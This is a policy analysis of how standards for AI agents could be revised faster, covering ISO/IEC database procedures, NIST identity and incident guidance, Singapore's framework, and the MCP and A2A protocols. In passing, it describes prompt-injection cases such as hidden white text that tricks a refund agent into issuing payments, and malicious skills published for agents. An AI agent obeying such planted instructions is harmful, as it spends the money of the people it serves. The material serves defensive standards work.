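Two ISO and IEC procedures could support faster revision. One is a maintenance agency, a body that updates a document needing frequent changes. The boards that oversee technical work must approve the agency's rules and specifically authorise any power to change the text, so the committee has to ask for that power before it publishes the standard. The other is a standard in the form of a database, which has no fixed period of stability. IEC already keeps its graphical symbols for equipment in a database.

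Suppose that in January attackers start hiding instructions in photographs of receipts, and a national body submits a change request for the threat list. Under the ISO/IEC database procedure, the team normally has up to four weeks to prepare the request, followed by eight weeks for comments and up to four to revise the entry. National bodies then vote for six weeks, and approval requires the same double majority as a full standard. Reporting the result can take four weeks, and preparing the entry for publication two more. The new attack would be on the list after 28 weeks, in July.

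At METR's latest doubling time, the tasks that agents can complete would become about three and a half times as long during those 28 weeks. That is a large change, but much smaller than the change over the 41 months planned for the vocabulary's amendment. National bodies also vote on the entries separately, so a dispute about one attack doesn't have to delay the others. But creating the database would take as long as writing an ordinary standard, because it goes through the same main stages.

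Keeping political decisions in the core is harder than it looks. Suppose the core allows an agent to fail at most 1% of the attacks on the list. The shop's agent fails one of the 100 attacks, so it passes. The team then adds 20 attacks, and the agent fails three of them. It has now failed four out of 120, or 3.3%, although neither the agent nor the core has changed. The people who choose the attacks therefore partly decide how strict the standard is. This is a good reason to keep the national vote on new entries, even though a maintenance agency acting alone would be faster.

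### Triggers, expiry dates and pre-standard groups

Committees can already start a revision whenever they think one is necessary, but nothing requires them to check whether one is. One proposal is to have certain events trigger a review automatically. This would be particularly useful now, because there seem to be almost seven months with no new scheduled reviews. *ISO/IEC Directives Part1 2026年版の改訂ポイント* (濱岡, 2026), a briefing for Japanese committee members, reports that ISO and IEC stopped launching new systematic reviews on 5 October 2026. The stability dates that replace them apply from 1 May 2027.

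A trigger for reviewing a standard needs a good measure. A committee might review its standard whenever METR's time horizon has quadrupled since the content freeze. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, this would take about seven months, so a standard published a year after the freeze would be due for review before it came out. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the review would be due two months after publication. In either case, the trigger wouldn't show which clause had failed.

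Measuring the failure itself would be better. For example, a review could start when a new attack works on more than a fifth of the agents that pass the current tests, or when companies report a certain number of losses from the same cause. Loss reports would arrive later and depend on companies admitting what had happened. Standards bodies seem to have little experience with automatic triggers, so it isn't clear how many false alarms the triggers would cause. A trigger would only start a review, and the revision would still take as long as usual.

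Some documents already expire. A PAS or workshop agreement lasts at most six years, after which ISO or IEC must convert it into another kind of document or withdraw it. International standards have no maximum lifetime. A two-year expiry date on a test method for agents would make the committee decide whether the test still worked. But if the committee missed the date, companies would have no agreed test, which could be worse than an old one. A safer rule would keep the expired test available, with a clear warning, and stop auditors from issuing new certificates based on it.

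Pre-standard groups do some of the work before the formal standards process begins. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) suggested a joint group with ISO and IEC to develop a reference architecture (a shared plan of a system's main parts), a risk classification and a framework for testing in a closed environment. ITU has used similar groups for health and disaster management. The report also argued that no formal standard yet covered secure connections between agents and tools, or limits on systems that modify themselves.

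A joint group might save a later committee a year of drafting, but the total time would fall only if that committee accepted the group's work. If the two groups had different members, the second could repeat the first's arguments. The strongest reason to form a joint group is that it could test its ideas before anyone voted on them, since a ballot can't test them.

### Machine-readable standards and AI help

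A machine-readable standard is one that software can use directly. If the threat list were a database, a company's testing system could download each new attack the day it appeared and run it overnight. If the list is published only as text, an engineer has to notice the new edition, buy it and turn the text into tests.

Some standards already fix only a format and leave the contents to others. CSAF standardizes the format of security advisories, so a software company can announce a new flaw at any time without a ballot. SPDX is a format for listing the components of a software product. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — SPDX® Specification V3.0*, now at the enquiry stage, also covers AI models and datasets. An agent's owner could use such a list to find out within minutes whether the agent relies on a tool with a known flaw. Standardizing only the format saves time after publication, but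 even formats can be slow to change, as the international edition of SPDX that V3.0 will replace dates from 2021.

Committees could also use AI to draft text, find contradictions between clauses, prepare translations, group similar comments and suggest replies for an editor to check. If AI halved the 54 weeks that the ordinary ISO process allows for office work, a project would finish about six months sooner. There doesn't seem to be good published evidence on how much time committees have saved with AI, so this estimate is only a rough guide to what is possible.

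AI could also create more work for committees. ISO and IEC require them to respond to every comment, and AI makes it easy to write thousands. A company that wanted to delay a standard could submit a long list of plausible objections, and committees might then need AI to keep up. People should still make the final decisions, because a program that summarises 200 comments can easily leave out an important objection.

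### What faster revision costs

Review gets weaker when fewer people see a text or have less time to read it. In the CSAF submission, for example, the experts who knew most about the subject did not receive the official ballot. Weaker review matters less for a threat list, where an error could be corrected within six months, than for the core, where it might last for years.

Frequent changes also favour organisations with staff to follow them. Standard Norge estimates that active international participation takes more than 100 hours a year plus travel, and that sitting on a Norwegian committee that follows the work takes more than 40. It adds that small and medium-sized companies, which make up 99% of businesses in Europe, are often under-represented. With two updates a year, each with eight weeks of comments and six of voting, a comment period or vote would be open for 28 weeks a year. But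 a small charity might find it easier to comment on five new attacks than on a whole standard. Fixed dates for each update would help people plan.

If standards were revised faster, certified companies would have to repeat tests more often. Annual checks are possible for at least some AI products. According to Faveri and colleagues, New York City lets employers use automated hiring tools only if the tools have had an independent bias audit within the past year. But if the threat list changed twice a year, a company with ten certified agents would face 20 rounds of testing annually. Auditors could limit each round to the new attacks and give companies six months to comply. Adding an attack to the list would already take 28 weeks, so with those six months, more than a year could pass before every certified agent had been tested against it.

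Countries may also end up with different versions. Even within Europe, they may keep national standards that conflict with a European Technical Specification. Even a small change needs several publications. The vocabulary's amendment, for example, has separate international, European and German versions. *Information technology* (2025), a page from Germany's standards body, DIN, lists the German project as starting seven months after the international one. A shared database would give everyone the same entries on the same day, although translations could still arrive later.

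The hardest problem is legal, because a new version of a standard has no legal effect until it is cited in the EU's Official Journal. If a threat list changed every six months and each citation took three months, as it did for the first AI standard, the newest version would have no legal effect half the time. A company might have to test against the old list to satisfy the authorities and the new one for its own safety.

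Lawmakers could avoid this by citing only the core, with its duty to test against the latest list. But then a change to the list would change what the law requires without any decision by lawmakers or the Commission. As a compromise, new attacks could take effect automatically, while the Commission would have to approve any change to the core or to the number of failures the core allows. The maintenance team would still have some power over the law, as the example with 20 new attacks shows, so the names of its members and their employers should be public.

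The table assumes that a good draft already exists where a route requires one.

| Mechanism | Time saved | Agreement kept | Best use for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping the committee stage | About 12 weeks | Full national vote, but less discussion | A text the experts already agree on |
| Skipping the final vote | Up to 18 weeks | Full enquiry vote | A draft that needs no technical changes |
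| Adopting an existing text | Most of the drafting; 22 to 30 weeks in total | Full national vote, but no changes to the text | Message formats and proof of identity |
| Technical Specification | One 8-week ballot replaces 18 weeks of voting | Two-thirds of participating members voting | New test methods |
| PAS | Same voting time; three or four months in total | Simple majority | Urgent interim requirements |
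| Technical Report | Same voting time | Simple majority | Describing failures and terms |
| Workshop agreement | All national ballots; about five months in total | Only the people who take part | Early guidance for one industry |
| ISO/IEC amendment | Little or none for the AI vocabulary | Full national vote | Small changes to the core |
| Early revision | Up to six years of waiting | Full national vote | Known gaps in a standard about to come out |
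| IEEE amendment | Later ballots can take ten days | 75% of votes for or against | Updating interfaces |
| IEEE or ITU pre-standard work | Possibly some drafting time | Only the people who take part | Shared terms and trial tests |
| Database annex | 28 weeks for an update, instead of years | Full national vote on each entry | Threat lists and some test methods |
| Automatic review | The wait for a scheduled review | Same as the revision that follows | Tests that new attacks get past |
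| Expiry date | None directly, but it forces a decision | Same as the document that replaces it | Test methods |
| AI help with drafts and comments | Perhaps six months, but unmeasured | Unchanged if people make the decisions | Sorting comments and checking consistency |

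## Can government guidance and industry specifications fill the gap?

Government agencies and companies can publish documents about AI agents without a ballot of national bodies, and several did so in 2025 and 2026. These documents fill part of the gap. They include detailed advice on giving an agent an identity and specifications for connecting it to tools. They offer less help in deciding what the agent should be allowed to do, and they contain little that an auditor could test.

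Work that skips the ballot can still be slow. In November 2026, nine months after NIST asked for views on agent identity, its main project on the subject was still at the planning stage.

### NIST's agent work in 2026

NIST began the year with two consultations, one of them on how to secure agents. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the security consultation covered human oversight, testing, the monitoring of agents at work and the risks of tool use. Comments on it closed on 9 March.

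The other came from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which shows companies how to solve security problems with products they can already buy. On 5 February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. The center took comments until 2 April.

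On 17 February, NIST announced the AI Agent Standards Initiative. It planned to help industry write standards, support open-source protocols, and fund or carry out research on agent security and identity. From April, it also planned to hold listening sessions for finance, health care and education on what was stopping organisations from adopting AI. NIST presented the programme partly as a way of "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", which may make other countries more cautious about any draft it produces.

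The identity paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference talk on 10 November. NIST had received only 57 comments on its 2024 standards plan, so interest was high. But the description still calls the demonstration project "planned", 278 days after the paper came out. NIST wrote the whole Generative AI Profile in slightly less time, probably in part because it had a fixed deadline.

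The responses did lead to some advice. *Back to the Future* (Fisher and Galluzzo, 2026), published on 27 August, described the mistakes companies were making when they gave agents access to their systems. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in the series, followed on 27 October. Blog posts are quick to write and easy to correct, but customers can't easily write them into contracts.

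### What the identity advice would change

If the shop from the earlier example gives its refund agent an employee's login, the payment system will record the agent's refunds as the employee's, and nobody will be able to show which of them issued a given refund. NIST found that people commonly share their credentials with agents. It recommends giving each agent its own identity and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

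NIST also warns against long-lived API keys, which work like passwords for programs. Anyone who obtains such a key can use it, and companies often leave keys unprotected in settings files and logs. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) describes a breach at Moltbook, a social network for agents, that exposed 1.5 million of the agents' API tokens. Tokens that expired after a few minutes and worked with only one service would have been much less useful to a thief.

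Companies can fix most of this without waiting for new standards. NIST recommends OAuth 2.0, which lets a program act for someone without knowing their password. It also recommends the X.509 format for digital certificates, which the ITU introduced in 1988. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

Identity alone wouldn't have saved the shop's money, though. The refund agent could have had its own name, a fresh token and permission to issue refunds, and the white text would still have tricked it. A newer specification, Rich Authorization Requests, could help by allowing much narrower permissions, so the shop could authorise a $75 refund for one kettle instead of refunds in general. Another, Transaction Tokens, aims to carry these limits along when one agent passes work to the next, so the payment agent would receive them too. But a person or another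 program would still have to decide that the shop owed $75.

Human approval is harder to standardise. NIST compares repeated permission requests from agents to an attack in which someone sends login requests until a tired user accepts one. It acknowledges that there may be no standards for this problem, and points to early practices such as having a person approve a plan for the whole task.

The planned demonstration also excludes external agents from untrusted sources, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, so the shop would learn how to manage its own agent but not how to deal with a customer's. NIST considers consumer agents the greater challenge, because a business may be unable to tell an agent from the person whose login it uses. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that works on login standards, is looking at ways to tie an agent's credentials to its user, but this work is at an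 early stage.

### The incident practices and a new name

In October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It contains ten voluntary practices that deal with incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

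NIST had held a workshop on incident management on 14 May with more than 400 participants (NIST, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). If the practices grew out of that workshop, they took about five months to produce. They may have started separately, so this is only a rough guide to how fast the agencies can work. The workshop report came out on 2 November, after the practices.

By then, the NIST centre that co-wrote the practices had changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that President Trump issued an executive order in September telling agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" or "superintelligence". Most people in the field use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical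 intellect that surpasses human abilities, but NIST now uses it for systems that companies already sell. ISO still calls these systems AI, so a company comparing NIST and ISO documents has to know that both terms refer to the same systems.

### Dated editions

NIST has three ways to revise its guidance quickly or help others start sooner. The first is to publish a document in dated editions, as it does with its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The taxonomy classifies the attacks, describes possible defences, and gives other authors a shared vocabulary.

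The taxonomy started slowly. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019) came out as a draft in October 2019 and was open for comments until January 2020. NIST replaced it with another draft 41 months after publishing it. NIST has no equivalent of ISO's cancellation rule to make it finish a draft.

The new draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023) came out on 8 March 2023 and stayed open for comment until the end of September. The final version is dated 4 January 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published NIST Guidance on Adversarial Machine Learning Threats (NIST.AI.100-2 E2023)*. The next edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) followed almost 15 months later, on 24 March 2025. It sorted attacks into those on predictive systems, such as classifiers, and those on generative systems.

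With the 2025 edition, NIST said it planned to update the taxonomy every year, but it did not release a draft of the next edition until 9 November 2026 (NIST, 2026), with comments due by 18 December. After the 2023 comment deadline, NIST took about 14 weeks to publish the final version. If it takes as long this time, the new edition will come out in late March 2027, two years after the last one.

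Although the draft is a routine update, it changes subject substantially. It concentrates on attacks on agents and adds a separate index of them, so other documents can cite a specific attack. A formal standard could use such an index for its threat list, and its committee could then spend its time on the tests. But the taxonomy doesn't set requirements that a company could pass or fail.

Small corrections can be much faster. NIST uploaded a corrected file eight days after it released the 2025 edition, mainly to fix the authors' affiliations and the descriptions of figures. But when it found another error in June, it left the correction for a later update. The work also depends on a small group. Vassilev and five coauthors came from NIST, a university, Cisco, and the British and American government institutes for AI safety and security. A group that size can agree quickly, but it can fall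 behind if one or two people are busy.

### Profiles, overlays and zero drafts

The second method is to add to an existing framework, as NIST did with the Generative AI Profile. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) likewise adds to the agency's Cybersecurity Framework, and keeps that framework's structure so that security teams can navigate the profile.

Even this took a year to reach a preliminary draft, in December 2025, and NIST planned a fuller public draft after that. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that more than 6,500 people belonged to the group that contributed. In the same article, Melissa Ruzzi of the security company AppOmni criticised the draft for having no guidance on systems in which one AI directs another or agents use other AI tools. Drafters who work from an existing framework have headings to fill in, but they may be more likely to overlook subjects that don't fit those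 headings.

A control overlay is more specific. NIST has a large catalogue of security controls for computer systems, and an overlay is a selection of the controls that matter for a certain kind of system, with guidance on how to apply them. In August 2025 NIST proposed a set of overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. One general control is "least privilege", which means that a program gets only the access it needs. For the refund agent, an overlay might turn this into a rule that an auditor could check, such as that the refund tool should accept only orders with an approved return.

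Overlays would suit agents well because government agencies and many companies already use the catalogue. They would help less with problems outside security, such as an agent that misreads the returns policy. NIST also had yet to write the overlays described in the 2025 proposal, so companies could not apply them straight away.

The third method is the "zero draft". NIST collects ideas from the public, writes an early version of a standard, and offers it to a standards body, whose members can change it or turn it down. NIST started a pilot in 2025 and published outlines on two subjects: documenting models and datasets, and testing AI systems. Both matter for agents, though neither was specifically about them.

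A zero draft could save much of the time a working group spends on its first text, but it can't shorten the time members need to agree. If they disagree about how many failed tests to allow, they will still disagree when NIST proposes a number.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, released its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026, before NIST launched its initiative. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's risks in advance, make people accountable for it, use technical controls, and inform and train the people who work with it.

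IMDA's guidance is more useful to the refund shop than the older risk documents in one important way. It advises organisations to consider whether an agent's actions are reversible, and to have a person approve high-stakes or irreversible ones. A shop that followed this advice would at least have considered how to get its money back.

The framework is voluntary, and IMDA called it a living document when inviting feedback and examples. IMDA can therefore change the text without a vote. Singapore also uses the formal standards process, and in April 2026 it submitted a proposal on testing to SC 42.

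Ruan argues that Singapore's framework, like NIST's and the EU's AI Act, is broadly adequate for agents that one organisation designs and runs, but not for agents that find each other on the internet and interact without anyone in charge. His detailed list of gaps comes from a sociological theory of what every society needs, and readers who don't accept the theory may not accept the list. His practical point is still a good one, because a shop can limit what its own agent may do but can't set limits for a stranger's agent.

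### The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent

Companies had working specifications for agents well before any of this guidance came out. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, standardises how an AI application connects to tools and data, so developers don't have to write a new connection for every combination of model and tool. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025 with more than 50 partners, standardises how agents find and send tasks to each other. The refund shop could use MCP to connect its agent to the order database, and A2A to connect it to the payment agent.

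Both protocols now belong to projects at the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software. Google handed over A2A in June 2025, and Anthropic gave MCP to a new fund there, the Agentic AI Foundation, in December. Neither company owns its protocol any more, but company employees still do much of the work. Anyone can publicly propose a change to MCP, and a small group of core maintainers decides whether to accept it. Under the rules in force at the handover, the lead maintainers could veto that decision. A2A has a steering committee with members from large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

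These arrangements allow fast revision. Three new versions of MCP came out in 2025, in March, June and November. A2A reached version 0.3 in July 2025, less than four months after its release. An ISO project approved on the day Google announced A2A might not have had its first committee draft by then.

Authorisation in MCP improved over those versions. The March 2025 version added a method based on OAuth. In June the maintainers required clients to request tokens for a particular server, and servers to reject tokens issued for another server. This blocks one way a malicious tool could reuse an agent's access. The June version also introduced elicitation, which lets a tool request more information from the user partway through a task. As NIST notes, the specification warns against using elicitation to request sensitive information, because a tool could obtain a password and use it to impersonate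 the user.

MCP still leaves a lot to the company that uses it. Authorisation is optional, and a tool that runs on the user's own computer can use whatever credentials are available there. NIST is particularly worried about local agents that act with their user's full access. The specification says that users should agree to an agent's actions, but it also says that the protocol can't enforce this.

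A2A takes a similar approach. An agent publishes an "agent card" that describes its skills and the kinds of login it accepts. The calling agent must get its credentials outside A2A, and the receiving agent decides what a caller may do. In the version of the attack with two agents, the payment agent could verify that the request came from the shop's first agent. It would still issue the refunds, because A2A would give it no way to detect that white text had produced the request.

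This division is normal for a connection protocol. A shop and a bank need different limits, and one fixed limit in the protocol would suit neither. But this division also means a company can follow both specifications exactly and still leave its agent with no spending limit.

### How the routes compare

| Route | Speed | Who takes part and decides | What a tester can check | Legal effect | Risk of control by a few firms |
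|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC standard | Often more than three years | National bodies vote; their experts draft | Requirements and test methods, where included | Voluntary; more if a law or contract refers to it | Moderate, since large firms can afford to attend more |
| NIST guidance | About five months to two years for recent documents | Anyone can comment; NIST decides | Little in the taxonomy and posts; more in an overlay | Voluntary, but influences buyers and supervisors | Lower, though firms can supply authors and many of the comments |
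| Singapore's framework | Revision whenever IMDA chooses | Anyone can send feedback; IMDA decides | Little, as it mainly gives advice | Voluntary | Similar to NIST guidance |
| MCP and A2A | A few months between versions | Anyone can propose changes; maintainers or a steering committee decide | Message formats and the handling of tokens | None unless a contract requires them | High |

Industry specifications can be easier to test than government guidance. A laboratory can send an MCP server a token meant for another server and check whether it rejects the token, but it can't run an equivalent test on a recommendation to keep people accountable. Yet after a mistaken refund, accountability probably matters more than the format of the message that requested it.

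None of these documents gives a company the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard, but government guidance can still matter. Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence procurement and what supervisors expect, especially in industries like finance. A bank may feel some pressure to follow NIST's advice on agents even though no law requires it.

The risk that one interest group will take control is greatest for the protocols. MCP and A2A have no rule like IEEE's one-third limit on each interest group to protect shops, their customers or consumer groups. Anyone can copy the specifications and start a rival version, but that helps little if all the tools work only with the original.

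Industry groups can also write security guidance. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) reached version 1.0 on 20 March, before NIST had finished collecting comments on its own identity paper. OWASP's list and the Berkeley profile were similarly quick. A company can use whichever suits its purpose, but a customer who asks whether an agent is "secure" may get answers based on different documents.

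### Who uses them, and have any become formal standards?

Good evidence of adoption is scarce. A2A's 50 partners were companies that supported it at launch, and some may have built very little with it. The 600 responses to NIST's identity paper show interest in the subject but don't show that anyone follows the advice. The law firm Pillsbury says many organisations treat the AI RMF as the guiding document for their AI programmes, which is plausible but is the firm's impression rather than a survey finding.

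Large headline numbers can also mislead. Ruan reports that Moltbook had more than 770,000 registered agents, but only about 12% were active during the study period. A count of MCP servers or A2A agent cards could overstate use in the same way. It also wouldn't show how many companies had turned on the optional authorisation, which a security committee would most want to know.

A popular system can still be unsafe. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, had more than two million monthly users by March 2026. Anyone could publish skills to its public registry for the agents to install. Ruan reports that one attack used 1,184 malicious skills and that more than 135,000 copies of OpenClaw in 82 countries were exposed to the internet.

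The clearest movement towards formal standards is at the IETF, on how to identify agents. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the topic came up repeatedly at the IETF's San Francisco meeting. Two existing working groups discussed it, one on OAuth and one on the identities of programs that work across several systems. A separate exploratory session dealt with tracing what agents do on someone's behalf. Flanagan thinks much of the discussion covered old problems, such as delegation and accountability, and that people should first ask why they want to identify an agent. The answer affects the design, since a shop that wants to know whom to charge may need the customer's name, while one that wants to block a faulty agent may not.

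MCP or A2A could also go to ISO and IEC through the new adoption process. One precedent is SPDX, the format for listing software components, which was a Linux Foundation project before it became an international standard.

Timing would be a problem because the text can't change during adoption. Suppose the current process had existed in June 2025 and the owners of MCP had submitted that month's version the day it came out. If adoption had taken the full 30 weeks, ISO and IEC would have published the standard in mid-January 2026, about seven weeks after the next version of MCP replaced it. The owners could avoid this by submitting only the parts that have stopped changing, but even some basic parts, such as MCP's built-in sessions, were still due to change in July 2026.
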